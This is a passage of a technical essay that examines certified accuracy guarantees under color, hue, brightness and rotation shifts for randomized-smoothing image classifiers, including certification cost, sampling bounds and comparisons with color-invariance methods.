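Kumar and colleagues describe their color and brightness changes as natural shifts. The guarantee covers any shift of exactly this form, but not photographs taken in a room with warm bulbs. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a distance fixed in advance may miss more sophisticated shifts, such as perceptual changes, and suggest learned transformations as future work. A network that tolerates recoloring may well tolerate sensor noise too, but a developer would have to test that separately.

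### Clipping and rounding

Even a change made entirely in software can fall outside the family of transformations, because image files limit the range of each value and usually store only 256 levels.

Clipping breaks composability for any brightness change that can both brighten and darken. Brightening a pixel value of 0.8 by 0.3 gives 1.1, which the software clips to 1. Darkening by 0.3 then gives 0.7 instead of the original 0.8. A value of 0.9 would also have been clipped to 1, so no later step can recover the original value. Kumar and colleagues avoid clipping in their color transformation by dividing all values by the largest one.

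Rounding causes the same problem on a smaller scale. Halving a stored value of 101 gives 50.5, which the file must record as 50 or 51. Doubling the recorded value then gives 100 or 102 instead of 101. In their composability proofs, Kumar and colleagues treat pixel values as real numbers and do not discuss rounding.

Whether clipping and rounding weaken the guarantee depends on when they happen. They are harmless after the random transformation, because applying the same operation to the copies of both images cannot increase the total variation between them. The model can therefore clip and round every copy before passing it to the network.

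In *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) point out that moving each noisy copy to a valid value leaves the usual per-image certificate for Gaussian noise intact. They warn against discarding the invalid copies and counting votes only among the rest. If a filter discards nine copies out of ten and one label wins 90% of the remaining votes, only 9% of all copies were both kept and given that label, so it is wrong to enter 0.9 in the usual formula. In one of their examples, this mistake gives a radius of 0.19, although the predicted label changes at a distance of 0.1.

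They also prove that discarding copies outside the valid set is safe when that set is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Images whose values all lie between 0 and 1 form a convex set, so a model with Gaussian pixel noise could safely discard copies outside that range.

Clipping or rounding causes a problem when it happens before the random transformation, because it is then part of the shift. The image that reaches the model is no longer T(x, θ) for any θ, so step 3 of the proof fails. The results of Khilji and colleagues do not fix this, since they concern the noise around a given image, and here that image is already off the curve of images T(x, θ). Strictly, a guarantee for added brightness covers stored images only if the brightness changes by whole levels and nothing clips. A network will rarely react to a difference of half a level, but the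 proof has to cover base models that do.

### Rotation and other transformations that do not compose

Rotations also fail to compose, because the pixels of a rotated image seldom line up with the original grid, so software computes each new value as a weighted average of nearby original pixels. The same happens when a single row of pixels is shifted. Moving the values 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 right by half a pixel, averaging neighbors, gives 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0. Another half pixel gives 0, 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, but a single move by a whole pixel gives 0, 0, 0, 1, 0. Similarly, as Li and colleagues illustrate, rotating an image twice by 15 degrees does not give quite the same image as rotating it once by 30.

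Researchers have found two ways around this for per-image certificates. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, first prove that if a transformation composes, the certified radius of Cohen and colleagues carries over, with the change measured in parameters instead of pixels. For rotations they then define the interpolation error,

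T(T(x, γ), β) − T(x, γ + β),

where γ is the attacker's angle and β the random one. They look for a number E that the ℓ2 size of this error almost never exceeds. Their system adds pixel noise to each randomly rotated copy and takes a vote, which gives an inner classifier whose label provably stays the same for pixel changes up to E. This inner classifier cannot distinguish two rotations from the equivalent single one. A second vote, over the random angles, then works as if rotations composed. Their estimates of E also include the error from rounding to 8 bits.

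The system has three versions, which differ in their treatment of E:

- BaseSPT ignores the error, so it gives no certificate.
- DistSPT estimates E from sample images. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32 color images in ten classes, E = 0.55 was large enough for 99% of the images.
- IndivSPT starts from the image it receives. It computes upper and lower limits for each pixel of every original that could have produced this image, and bounds the error for all of them at once. It needs the unknown original because proving the prediction stable around the received image is not enough: rotating that image back does not restore the original.

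The two layers of voting make certification slow. With 50 random angles and 15,000 noisy copies for each, DistSPT took about 90 seconds to certify one CIFAR-10 image.

Fischer and colleagues tested BaseSPT, for which the composability assumption is broken, on CIFAR-10 images rotated by up to 30 degrees, choosing the worst of 100 random angles each time. The base model's accuracy fell from 91% to 26%, while the smoothed model still reached 85% on the attacked images. Small failures of composability may therefore do little harm in practice, although a search over 100 random angles is a weak attack.

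TSS uses a broader classification. Li and colleagues call a transformation resolvable if applying it twice always equals applying it once with some other parameter:

T(T(x, α), β) = T(x, γ_α(β)).

The function γ_α must be smooth and must map different parameters to different values. Additive composability is the case γ_α(β) = α + β. Changing brightness and contrast together, by adding b to each value and then multiplying by e^k, is resolvable but not additive. For example, if an earlier step has doubled the contrast, adding 0.1 has the same effect as adding 0.05 before the doubling. Lemma 1 would still hold for resolvable transformations, but step 3 would give T(x₁, γ_θ(δ)), and ψ would have to bound the total variation between δ and γ_θ(δ). Kumar and colleagues consider only the additive case.

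Li and colleagues also count translation as additive if reflected pixels fill the gap at the edge. That is doubtful under the usual meaning of reflection, because a pixel pushed off one side does not return when the image moves back. Translation is exactly additive if pixels that leave on one side re-enter on the other.

TSS does not use random transformations for rotation and scaling. It treats these as differentially resolvable, which means that a resolvable transformation can turn any version of the image into any other. Addition is enough here, since the image at 16 degrees is the image at 15 degrees plus the difference between them. TSS rotates the image to many closely spaced angles and uses pixel noise to certify a radius around each result. It then bounds how fast the pixel values can change with the angle, to prove that the image at every angle in between lies within the certified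 radius of a neighbor. This method needs a fixed range of angles, such as ±30 degrees, so it suits a limit on how much each image is transformed better than a limit on the average.

The method of Fischer and colleagues can extend to an average budget. If the randomized model adds Gaussian pixel noise after its random rotation, the angle noise covers the intended rotation and the pixel noise covers the interpolation error. By the triangle inequality, the accuracy loss is at most ψ for the average angle plus ψ for the average error size, each with its own noise level. In a version of DistSPT that estimates E separately for each CIFAR-10 image, the average E was 0.34. With pixel noise of σ = 0.5, an error of that size could lower accuracy by up to 27 percentage points, in addition to the loss from the rotation.

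The same sum restores the guarantee for rounded brightness changes. Rounding can move a CIFAR-10 image by at most 0.11 in ℓ2 distance, which lowers certified accuracy by up to 9 percentage points with the same pixel noise. These reductions are large, even though the errors are invisible, because the bound must hold for the worst possible base model.

### Where would a value for ε come from?

A user can obtain the certificate without computing a Wasserstein distance, but to rely on it they need a reason to believe that the actual shift is no larger than ε.

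In their experiments, Kumar and colleagues knew ε because they produced the shifts themselves. For some shifts, they drew the parameters from a known distribution, so a formula gives the parameters' average size, which is about 1.6 times the standard deviation for three independent Gaussian parameters. For attacks on pixel values, they measured the average change on the test images and added a safety margin from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to fall below the true one.

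Someone using a camera in a new room could imitate the second method with paired photographs. With the camera on a tripod, she could photograph 200 objects in daylight and again under the lamps, then find the parameter that best turns each daylight image into its lamp-lit version. If no parameter can be larger than 2 and their average size is 0.5, adding a margin of 0.21 gives ε = 0.71 with 99% confidence. The objects must be a random sample from the distribution on which she certified the model. The fit will also leave differences in noise and shadow, which this ε does not cover.

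Known camera settings are a better basis for ε. If software recolors the stored images itself, it can record the parameter for each one, and the change belongs to the transformation family except for clipping and rounding. If the software never applies a parameter larger than r, ε = r is guaranteed without any measurement.

Ordinary unpaired photographs do not help estimate the Wasserstein distance. The usual estimate compares two samples, but almost any two images from separate samples, such as photographs of two different chairs, are infinitely far apart under d_T. The distance also requires labels, which the new images don't have.

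A developer can instead start from the loss of accuracy she is willing to accept. With Gaussian noise, a loss of at most 10 points corresponds to an average change of about a quarter of σ. She can then judge whether the lighting is likely to stay within that limit. Her judgment has to cover the whole period of use, since she can't use paired photographs taken on a bright afternoon to estimate ε for the same room at night.

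## How is the certificate computed, and what does it cost?

Once a developer has chosen ε, the only unknown in the guarantee is the randomized model's accuracy on the original distribution. She can estimate this accuracy from labeled test images, without any images from the shifted distribution. Kumar and colleagues give the procedure as two short algorithms.

The prediction algorithm simply runs the randomized model once.

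To certify the accuracy, the developer takes five steps:

1. Draw a labeled example (x, y) from D, and one random copy x′ of its image.
2. Score 1 if the base model labels x′ as y, and 0 if it does not.
3. Repeat this n times and add up the scores.
4. From the total, compute a number p_low that lies below the true accuracy with confidence 1 − α.
5. Return p_low − ψ(ε).

Kumar and colleagues usually set α to 0.001, which means 99.9% confidence. For step 4 they use a method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. Suppose the base model labels k of the n copies correctly. The Clopper-Pearson bound p_low is the accuracy at which k or more correct labels would have a probability of exactly α. If the model's true accuracy were lower, this result would be even less likely. For example, if all 10 of 10 copies get the correct label, the equation p¹⁰ = 0.001 gives p_low = 0.50. For 1,000 out of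 1,000, p_low is 0.993. The method uses exact binomial probabilities, so it is valid for any n as long as the draws are independent.

The table shows the result when 88% of the copies get a correct label and the smoothing noise is Gaussian. The last column is for a shift of ε = 0.5σ, where ψ(ε) is 19.7 percentage points.

| Draws | Sampling margin | p_low | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.0 points | 87.0% | 67.2% |
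| 100,000 | 0.3 points | 87.7% | 67.9% |

Taking ten times as many draws raises the certified accuracy by only 0.7 points, because nearly all of the reduction comes from ψ. The developer needs only one run for all values of ε. Of these two terms, only p_low depends on the random draws, so the 99.9% confidence applies to the whole curve of certified accuracy against ε at once.

The Clopper-Pearson method works only for scores of 0 or 1. For a score that can take values in between, such as region overlap, one can use Hoeffding's inequality instead, which gives a margin of 0.6 percentage points for 100,000 draws.

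### More draws than test images

Kumar and colleagues certify each model with 100,000 samples, but the CIFAR-10 test set has only 10,000 images. Training images can't supply the rest because the base model has already been fitted to them, so the samples must use each test image about ten times, with fresh noise each time.

Kumar and colleagues write that the lower bound holds for the entire distribution, not just for the samples. That is true if every draw is a new image. If images repeat, the bound still holds for the average accuracy on the 10,000 test images, but it may be slightly too high for the population they came from. The paper doesn't explain how the images repeat, so anyone who needs a figure exact to the percentage point would need to check the released code.

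Suppose each test image supplies ten copies and 88% of all copies get a correct label. If every image has the same 88% chance, the margin of 0.3 points also holds for the population. But if the model is always right on 88% of the images and always wrong on the rest, nine of the ten copies add no information, so there are effectively only 10,000 draws and the margin should be 1 point. Keeping the 0.3-point margin would lower the confidence from 99.9% to about 84%.

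Real models fall between these extremes, so at this accuracy a CIFAR-10 certificate could be up to 0.7 points too high when applied to the population. This error is small compared with ψ. A developer can avoid it by drawing one copy of each test image and accepting the 1-point margin.

### Choosing the noise after seeing the results

For color shifts and for changes in brightness and saturation, Kumar and colleagues plot a separate curve for each pair of training noise and smoothing noise. A developer reading such a plot will naturally pick the pair with the highest certified accuracy at her ε. Each p_low has a probability of up to 0.001 of being too high, and the highest curve is more likely than the others to be high by chance.

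If she compares 20 pairs, the chance that at least one bound is too high can reach 20 × 0.001, or 2%. Dividing α by 20 restores 99.9% confidence that all 20 bounds hold. This raises the margin from 0.32 to 0.40 points with 100,000 draws, and from 1.0 to 1.3 points with 10,000. The correction remains valid when all the bounds use the same test images, because adding up the error probabilities does not require independence. Kumar and colleagues do not mention this correction, but it would hardly change their curves.

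She could also pick the noise on one set of test images and certify on another. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) do something similar in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, which is about per-image certificates that take less computation. They choose a threshold using one batch of random noise and validate it with a fresh batch. They use the same images in both phases, which the proof of their guarantee allows, but a bound on population accuracy would need fresh images as well.

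### The networks and the undefended baseline

The experiments on color, hue, brightness and saturation share one setup. For CIFAR-10, Kumar and colleagues train a ResNet-110, a standard 110-layer image network, for 90 epochs (passes through the training data), which takes a few hours on one NVIDIA GeForce RTX 2080 Ti graphics card. For SVHN, a collection of photographed digits, they train the smaller ResNet-20 for 40 epochs, which takes about twenty minutes. They train models with several levels of random transformation and then certify each model with several levels of smoothing noise. Computing one certificate takes about 25 seconds.

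They compare the certified accuracies with the accuracy of an undefended baseline, a base model trained without noise that receives the shifted images directly. They shift each image with a random transformation whose parameters have a known average size. For a color shift with an average size of ε = 0.5, for example, each of the three Gaussian parameters needs a standard deviation of 0.31.

This compares certified accuracy, a worst-case guarantee over every shift in the ball, with the baseline's average-case performance under a single random shift. In the first version of the paper, Kumar and colleagues say that they chose random shifts because natural changes are not adversarial, and that a worst-case attack could lower the baseline further.

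If the certified accuracy is above the baseline, the randomized model is certain (up to the confidence level) to be more accurate than the undefended model under that random shift. If it is below, we cannot tell which model is more accurate, because the randomized model may do much better than its guarantee. We could find out by measuring the randomized model's accuracy under the same random shifts.

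The comparison also includes a base model trained with noise but used without randomization. For small shifts, the certified accuracy stays reasonably close to this model's measured accuracy, so training on transformed images may provide much of the practical tolerance to a shift. The random draw at prediction time makes it possible to prove a bound.

### How many times does the network have to run?

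Computation is usually measured in forward passes, each of which is one run of the network on one image. The randomized model needs one forward pass per prediction, the same as the base model. Certification adds 100,000 passes, which are run once, before the model goes into use.

Per-image smoothing takes far more computation. Kumar and colleagues estimate that certifying a single image this way takes roughly as many samples as their certificate for the whole distribution. At 25 seconds per 100,000 passes, certifying all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images individually would take almost three days, and every new image would need its own certificate. However, per-image certificates show which predictions are stable, which the accuracy theorem can't do.

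Zargarbashi and colleagues try to keep some of that information with much less computation. Their version of per-image smoothing uses 2,000 forward passes per image, 50 to choose the label by majority vote and 1,950 to certify it. Their system, ProxC, replaces the 1,950 certification passes with one. It adds noise to the image once, runs the base model, and approves the label if the model's score for it exceeds a threshold.

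The system sets the threshold by running the full certificate on 200 to 500 unlabeled images. The faster rule can approve an image by mistake only if the full certificate fails on that image, so the system picks the lowest threshold at which the rule seldom approves such images. It also accounts for the effect of an attack on the model's score when setting the threshold.

The guarantee is marginal, meaning it holds on average over images but not for each one. With a tolerance of 5%, on average at most 5% of future images will be approved even though an attack within the radius has changed their label. The 5% is a share of all images, so the share among approved images can be larger. In the ImageNet test below, ProxC approved 56% of the images, and the tolerance would allow mistakes on up to 9% of those.

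The test used a ResNet-50 network, noise of σ = 0.5 and attacks of size up to 0.14:

| | Full certificate | ProxC |
|---|---|---|
| Images approved | 70.1% | 56.1% |
| Approved with a correct label | 56.1% | 48.5% |
| Forward passes, including the vote for the label | 2,000 | 51 |

ProxC wrongly approved 2.3% of the images, well within the tolerance. The share it approves drops quickly as attacks get larger. At size 0.5, it approved 29% of the images, compared with 55% for the full certificate. A developer can also run the full certificate on every image that ProxC rejects. In the test above, this raised the share approved to 72% but took an average of 829 passes per image.

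ProxC and the accuracy theorem both save computation because their guarantees are averages over images. ProxC limits how often an attack goes unnoticed. It assumes a fixed attack budget for each image and needs no labels. The accuracy theorem limits the loss of accuracy and allows an average budget, but it needs labeled images. Zargarbashi and colleagues caution that their guarantee is sensitive to shifts in the clean images that an attacker starts from. If the lighting changes in a way the attack radius doesn't cover, the developer has to recalibrate the threshold on recent images. They also warn that the error rate can exceed the tolerance within a particular class, especially a rare one. Similarly, average accuracy can be high even when the model does badly on one class.

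### What a single draw gives up

The randomized model may give different labels for the same image on different calls. If it misclassifies an image in 12% of draws, the chance of at least one wrong label in ten independent draws is 1 − 0.88¹⁰, or 72%. This could be a nuisance in a photo album, but it would be a serious defect in a system that scans the same stop sign ten times and brakes only if all ten labels agree.

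A developer cannot tell from the average accuracy how common such images are. If the model is always right on 88% of the images and always wrong on the rest, only 12% of the images produce an error in ten tries, the same share as in one try.

A majority vote over several randomized copies of an image makes the answer steadier. If each copy has an 88% chance of being labeled correctly, returning the most common label among five copies reduces the chance of error from 12% to at most 1.4%. With the 50 copies that Zargarbashi and colleagues use, an error on this image is practically impossible. But if the same wrong label comes up in 60% of draws, voting turns a model that is right 40% of the time into one that is almost always wrong.

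Voting also weakens the accuracy guarantee. The theorem still applies if we treat the whole set of copies as one large random draw, but m copies reveal more about where the original image lies than one copy does. For Gaussian noise, the bound becomes

ψ(ε) = 2Φ(√m · ε/2σ) − 1.

At ε = 0.5σ, the limit on the loss of accuracy is 20 points with one copy, 42 with five and 92 with 50, which is close to no guarantee. When more copies vote, the label changes more sharply at the boundary between two classes. If many images lie just inside that boundary, a tiny average shift can move them all across it, and a large vote will then get nearly all of them wrong. The accuracy theorem therefore depends partly on the variation between calls.

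A developer could make the answers repeatable by fixing the random seed, so that the system always applies the same noise, but an attacker who knew the seed could then search for changes that succeed with that noise. Zargarbashi and colleagues rule this out in their setting by requiring fresh noise for every query, unknown to the attacker when choosing a change. The accuracy guarantee needs the same precaution. Even then, an attacker who can submit one image many times will eventually get a wrong label for it, unless the model labels it correctly under every draw of the noise.

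## What is guaranteed when color balance or hue shifts?

Kumar and colleagues describe a color shift by three parameters, θR, θG and θB. The shift multiplies every red value in the image by 2 to the power θR, does the same for green and blue with their own parameters, and then divides all values by the largest one:

CS(x, θ) = (2^θR · r, 2^θG · g, 2^θB · b) / M.

Here r, g and b are the color values of a pixel, and M is the largest value anywhere in the image after the multiplication. Every image starts with a largest value of 1, so θ = 0 leaves it unchanged.

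If the largest red, green and blue values in an image are 0.9, 1 and 0.8, then θ = (1, −1, 0) doubles red, halves green and leaves blue unchanged. The largest values become 1.8, 0.5 and 0.8, so M is 1.8. After scaling the channels and dividing by M, a gray pixel with the values (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) becomes (0.56, 0.14, 0.28), which is crimson.

Color shifts compose additively, meaning that applying θ₁ and then θ₂ gives the same image as applying θ₁ + θ₂ once. In total, both methods multiply the red values by 2 to the power θ₁R + θ₂R, treat green and blue likewise, and divide the whole image by the number that makes its largest value 1. Since the multipliers are the same, that number is also the same, so the resulting images are identical.

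The earlier bound ψ(ε) for Gaussian noise therefore applies if the randomized model draws its three parameters independently with standard deviation σ. The shift θ = (1, −1, 0) has size √2, or about 1.41. If the shifts have this size on average, certified accuracy falls by 62.3 percentage points at σ = 0.8 and by 5.6 points at σ = 10.

| Average size of the shift | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.41 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
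| Points lost at σ = 0.8 | 12.4 | 24.5 | 46.8 | 62.3 | 78.9 |
| Points lost at σ = 10 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 5.6 | 8.0 |

### Only relative gains count

Adding the same number to all three parameters has no effect, because it multiplies every value by the same factor and the division by M cancels that factor. Equal parameters, such as θ = (1, 1, 1), therefore leave the image unchanged.

The transformation distance is the size of the smallest parameter θ that turns one image into the other. To find it, subtract the mean of θ's three components from each of them and take the length of the resulting vector. Doubling the red values, θ = (1, 0, 0), has a distance of 0.82 rather than 1, because (2/3, −1/3, −1/3) gives the same image and is shorter. For θ = (1, −1, 0), the mean is already zero, so the distance is the vector's own length, 1.41.

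One of the three parameter dimensions has no effect on the image, which affects the published comparison with an undefended model. For the random test shifts in that comparison, Kumar and colleagues used the average length of a vector of three Gaussian parameters, about 1.60 times their standard deviation s, as the Wasserstein bound. The average length in the other two dimensions is s·√(π/2), or about 1.25s, which is π/4 times the bound they used.

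The paper's plot therefore places the undefended model's accuracy too far to the right, which makes that model look more robust than it is. A test shift plotted at ε = 2 has an average size of 1.57. For a shift of that size, the certificate at σ = 10 loses 6.3 points instead of 8.0. The paper's claims are still correct because 1.60s is a valid upper bound, and the corrected comparison favors the randomized model slightly more than the published one.

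### What smoothing noise of 10 does to an image

The main comparison for color shifts uses training noise of 0.8 and smoothing noise of 10. The smoothing noise is very large, since a parameter of 10 multiplies a channel (the red, green or blue part of the image) by 1,024, and a parameter of −10 divides it by 1,024.

If two channels have equal maxima, the ratio between them after the random recoloring is 2 to the power of the difference between their parameters. This difference has a standard deviation of 14.1. In about 57% of draws, it exceeds 8 in either direction, and the weaker channel falls below 1/256 of the stronger one. An image file with 256 levels would keep almost nothing of that channel.

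If all three channels have equal maxima, both of the weaker ones fall below 1/256 of the strongest in about 44% of draws, which leaves an image in shades of pure red, green or blue. Both stay above that level in only about 16% of draws. The loss is only 5.6 points even though the noise hides a visible color shift by destroying most of the color in the image.

The base model was never trained on such images. With training noise of 0.8, the difference between two parameters has a standard deviation of 1.13, so a ratio of 256 practically never occurs.

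### Random channel selection

As σ grows further, the random differences between the channels become much larger than the original ones. Each channel is then the strongest in a third of the draws, and the other two vanish. Kumar and colleagues also test this limit directly by picking one of the three channels at random, scaling it so that its largest value is 1, and setting the other two to zero.

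A color shift multiplies each channel by a single number, and scaling the channel to a maximum of 1 removes that number again. The original image and the shifted one therefore have the same three possible copies with the same probabilities. The total variation between their smoothing distributions is 0, so ψ = 0, and the accuracy is the same for every color shift of any size. (An entirely black channel would need a separate rule, because nothing can scale it to 1.)

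Among base models trained on CIFAR-10 with different amounts of Gaussian color noise, the one trained with noise of 0.8 has the highest certified accuracy, 87.1% at every ε. A network trained only on moderately recolored images therefore classifies most objects correctly from a single color channel.

Gaussian smoothing can match this 87.1% only for small shifts. Its certified accuracy is a starting value, at most 100%, minus ψ(ε). Even a perfect model's certified accuracy would fall below 87.1% once ε exceeded 0.26 at σ = 0.8, or 3.25 at σ = 10. With a more realistic starting value of 90%, these limits drop to 0.06 and 0.73. If only certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 matters, discarding two channels is usually better than tuning the Gaussian noise.

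### Hue as an angle

A second family of shifts changes hue. Software can describe each pixel by its hue, saturation and brightness instead of its red, green and blue values. Hue is an angle on the color circle, with red at 0°, green at 120° and blue at 240°. Saturation measures how far the color is from gray.

A hue shift adds the same angle θ to the hue of every pixel and leaves saturation and brightness unchanged. Rotating by 120° turns an orange pixel (1, 0.5, 0) into a bluish green one (0, 1, 0.5). Hue shifts compose, since two in a row equal a single shift by the sum of their angles, wrapping around at 360°. The size of a shift is the absolute value of its angle, which is never more than 180°.

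Smoothing rotates the hues by an angle drawn uniformly from the full circle. If a shift has already rotated them by 40°, the total rotation is still equally likely to be any angle. The randomized copies of the original and shifted images therefore have the same distribution, and ψ is again 0.

Kumar and colleagues certify 87.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at every ε. They trained several base models on random rotations between −β and β. Certified accuracy roughly increased with β and was highest for the model trained on the whole circle (β = 180°).

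For both of these smoothing distributions, the theorem limits the change in accuracy to zero, so the randomized model has the same accuracy on the shifted images as on the originals. The only uncertainty left is the sampling error in measuring that accuracy.

Hue rotation is a poor model of lighting. A warm bulb turns a white wall orange, but no hue rotation can tint the wall because white has zero saturation. The color shift better describes the room with warm bulbs. Hue rotation is also a poor model of repainting a car, because it changes the hue of the sky behind the car too. Few natural processes produce a true hue shift, though the tint control on an analog television came close and photo-editing software offers one as a slider.

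### How the undefended model fares

Kumar and colleagues report that for both color and hue shifts, the certified accuracy is often higher than the undefended model's measured accuracy. It is not always higher, because an undefended model loses little accuracy when the shift is very small, while the randomized model has already lost some to the noise.

For small hue shifts, the certified accuracy nearly equals the measured accuracy of the base model trained with noise but used without randomization. This makes sense because the hue certificate does not fall with ε, and a network trained on all hue rotations should be almost unaffected by them.

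The certification for color shifts shows similar trends across the noise levels on the digits of SVHN. This supports the method on a second dataset, but hardly on a harder kind of problem, because changing a digit's color doesn't change which digit it is. CIFAR-10 doesn't depend much on color either, as the 87.1% from single channels shows, so neither dataset tests the method on a task in which color matters much.

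### Removing the shift without noise

When ψ = 0, the randomness is unnecessary. The 87.1% is an average over three equally likely channels, so at least one channel must reach that accuracy on its own. A developer could always use that channel, scaled to a maximum of 1. The resulting model would be deterministic, just as robust to color shifts, and at least as accurate.

She can also keep all three channels and divide each by its own maximum. A shift that multiplies a channel by some number multiplies its maximum by the same number, so the division removes every color shift exactly. In the theorem's terms, the smoothing distribution puts all its probability on one image, which is the same before and after the shift, so again ψ = 0.

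A network that receives all three rescaled channels can in principle always match one that receives a random channel, because the three contain everything that random selection could provide. In practice it would probably do better, since it can also use the differences between channels, but Kumar and colleagues do not test this.

The idea is much older than certified robustness. Researchers in color constancy try to estimate the color of the light in a photograph and remove it. One classic method assumes that the brightest value in each channel comes from something white, which leads to the division above. Another, called gray-world, scales the channels so that their averages agree, and it is equally exact for color shifts. It is also less sensitive to a single bright reflection, which could change the scale of an entire channel when the brightest value sets that scale.

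In *A Simple Strategy to Provable Invariance via Orbit Mapping*, Gandikota, Geiping and colleagues (2022) describe a general method for making a network provably invariant to a set of transformations. The orbit of an image is the set of all images that the transformations can turn it into. If a fixed rule picks one image from each orbit, and the network receives only that image, its prediction is the same for every image in the orbit. Their simplest example is subtracting the mean from an image, which removes any constant added to all values.

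The same method should work for hue. One could average the hue directions of all pixels, weighted by saturation, and rotate all the hues together until this average points to red. This fails only if the weighted directions cancel out. The average then has no direction, and a second rule is needed to choose the rotation.

Gandikota and colleagues tested their method on rotated images, using a rule that turns each image until its average brightness gradient points upward. On CIFAR-10, a standard network had an accuracy of 94.0% on upright images, 40.1% on average over all angles, and 1.3% at the worst angle for each image. Applying the rule in both training and use changed these accuracies to 88.0%, 84.1% and 68.6%. The invariance is not exact, because rotating a pixel grid requires interpolation. Recoloring leaves every pixel in place, so the corresponding rule for color would avoid this problem,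 though rounding and clipping before the rule is applied would still cause small errors.

The six-point loss on upright images suggests that a fixed rule can discard useful information. Such a rule can also make similar objects look different. Gandikota and colleagues point out that their rule may give two cars different orientations, and a hue rule that depends on the background could likewise turn one car green and another blue. They recommend combining their rule with training on random transformations.

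### When color decides the label

Exact invariance to color shifts is harmful when two images with different labels differ only by a color shift. Suppose each image shows only the lit face of a signal lamp. Up to an overall scale, a red lamp has pixel values (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and a green one has (0.1, 0.8, 0.1). The shift θ = (−3, 3, 0) turns red into green, so a model that is invariant to color shifts must make the same prediction for both. If the two lamps are equally common, the model is right half the time.

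Finite noise removes only part of this information. When two equally common images have different labels, the best possible accuracy on randomized copies of them is (1 + TV)/2, where TV is the total variation between their smoothing distributions. The lamps are 4.24 apart, so for Gaussian noise this accuracy is (1 + ψ(4.24))/2. The table lists it alongside the certificate's loss when lighting shifts the images by 0.5 on average.

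| Smoothing noise | Best accuracy, red or green lamp | Points lost for ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.8 | 99.6% | 24.5 |
| σ = 2 | 85.6% | 9.9 |
| σ = 10 | 58.4% | 2.0 |
| exact invariance | 50% | 0 |

The same function ψ appears in both columns. It measures both how well the model can tell two colors apart and how much a shift might reduce accuracy. A developer would like ψ to be large at the distance between labels and small at the size of the lighting shifts, which is possible only if that distance is much greater than the shifts. With σ = 2, the compromise might be acceptable for the lamps. The published comparison uses noise of 10, which removes almost all of the color that Gaussian smoothing could have preserved, so this defense of finite noise does little to support the headline result.

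The lamp is an extreme case, because most photographs contain several colors. If a white post stands beside the lamp, dividing each channel by its maximum leaves every color unchanged, including red. Objects' colors can still be compared with one another after a global color shift, so exact invariance to the shift removes only the overall cast. Random channel selection discards far more, because a single channel cannot show how red compares with green at any point.

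In *Planckian Jitter*, Zini, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2022) give evidence that color can matter. They trained networks on unlabeled images to produce the same internal description for two altered copies of an image, then fitted a simple classifier to that description. One set of networks was trained with the usual strong color changes, including random hues and conversion to gray. Another was trained with only the color changes that realistic light sources could cause, along with slight changes in brightness and contrast.

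On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of everyday objects and animals, accuracy was 59.9% with the strong changes and 47.3% with the realistic ones. On pictures of 102 kinds of flowers, it was 30.0% with the strong changes and 42.8% with the realistic ones. Learning to ignore color therefore improved accuracy on CIFAR-100 but reduced it on the flowers.

Those pictures were only 32 pixels wide. When Zini and colleagues trained larger networks on images 224 pixels wide, the strong color changes did slightly better on flowers than the realistic ones, at 93.2% against 90.3%. They suspect that petal shapes and textures are clear enough at that size to make color less important. On a collection of textures, the realistic changes still did better, at 77.4% against 71.4%. How much accuracy is lost by ignoring color therefore depends on the task and on how much else the image shows. None of these experiments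 involved random recoloring at prediction time, so we can't infer from them what a certificate for flowers would be.

Color-equivariant networks offer another compromise: rotating the hue of the input rearranges their internal features in a known way instead of leaving them unchanged. The network can then recognize a shape in any hue while retaining information about that hue. Lengyel, Strafforello and colleagues (2023), in *Color Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, argue that full color invariance reduces a network's ability to discriminate, and report that equivariant networks are more robust to color changes between training and test images.

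*Learning Color Equivariant Representations* (2024) extends the approach to saturation. On CIFAR-10, its hue-equivariant network was about as accurate as a conventional one, and its features could sort pictures of cars by color, unlike the conventional network's. Under color shifts, it was also more accurate than conventional networks at finer distinctions, such as between car models or pet breeds. These accuracies were measured on particular shifts, so they do not bound the loss under every shift in a Wasserstein ball.

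### How large are real white-balance errors?

To use the color certificate, a developer needs to know how large real color casts are in units of θ. The developer can estimate this roughly from the five white-balance settings that Afifi and Brown used.

Compared with standard daylight, light at 2,850 kelvin, about the color temperature of a household bulb, has red, green and blue intensities in the proportions 1.85 : 0.83 : 0.23. Image files store roughly the 2.2th root of intensity, so dividing the base-2 logarithms of these numbers by 2.2 gives θ = (0.40, −0.13, −0.95). Subtracting the mean gives (0.63, 0.10, −0.73), which has a size of 0.97. A camera that mistakenly applies a 2,850-kelvin correction in daylight produces the opposite shift, a blue cast about as large as the bulb's orange one.

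| White-balance setting in daylight | 2,850 K | 3,800 K | 5,500 K | 6,500 K | 7,500 K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate size of θ | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

The color shift averages 0.35 over the five settings. For shifts of that average size, certified accuracy falls by 17.3 points at σ = 0.8 and by 1.4 at σ = 10. For comparison, when Afifi and Brown applied their simulated errors to the CIFAR-10 test images, the accuracy of AlexNet, an early deep network, fell 13.6 points, from 93.3% to 79.7%.

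The estimate depends on how one models the light. Zini and colleagues recolor images by multiplying the stored red, green and blue values by three factors, so each of their lights produces a color shift, apart from the later change in brightness and contrast. Their shift for light at 4,000 kelvin has a size of 0.88, almost twice the 0.45 that the simpler calculation gives, because they lower the light's lightness to a fixed value but keep its color coordinates, which exaggerates the tint. At 3,000 kelvin, the blue factor is almost zero and the size exceeds 6. Between 4,000 and 14,000 kelvin, where sizes stay below 0.9, the classifiers they trained on such lights kept a nearly constant accuracy.

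A more serious problem than the choice of units is that, strictly, a color cast from a white-balance error lies outside the family of color shifts, so the certificate does not apply. A camera sets the white balance by multiplying the three channels of the raw sensor values, then adjusts contrast, saturation and individual colors in nonlinear ways. In the finished image, the error therefore no longer amounts to one multiplier per channel. To imitate such errors in finished images, Afifi and Brown need a formula that also includes the squares and products of the color values.

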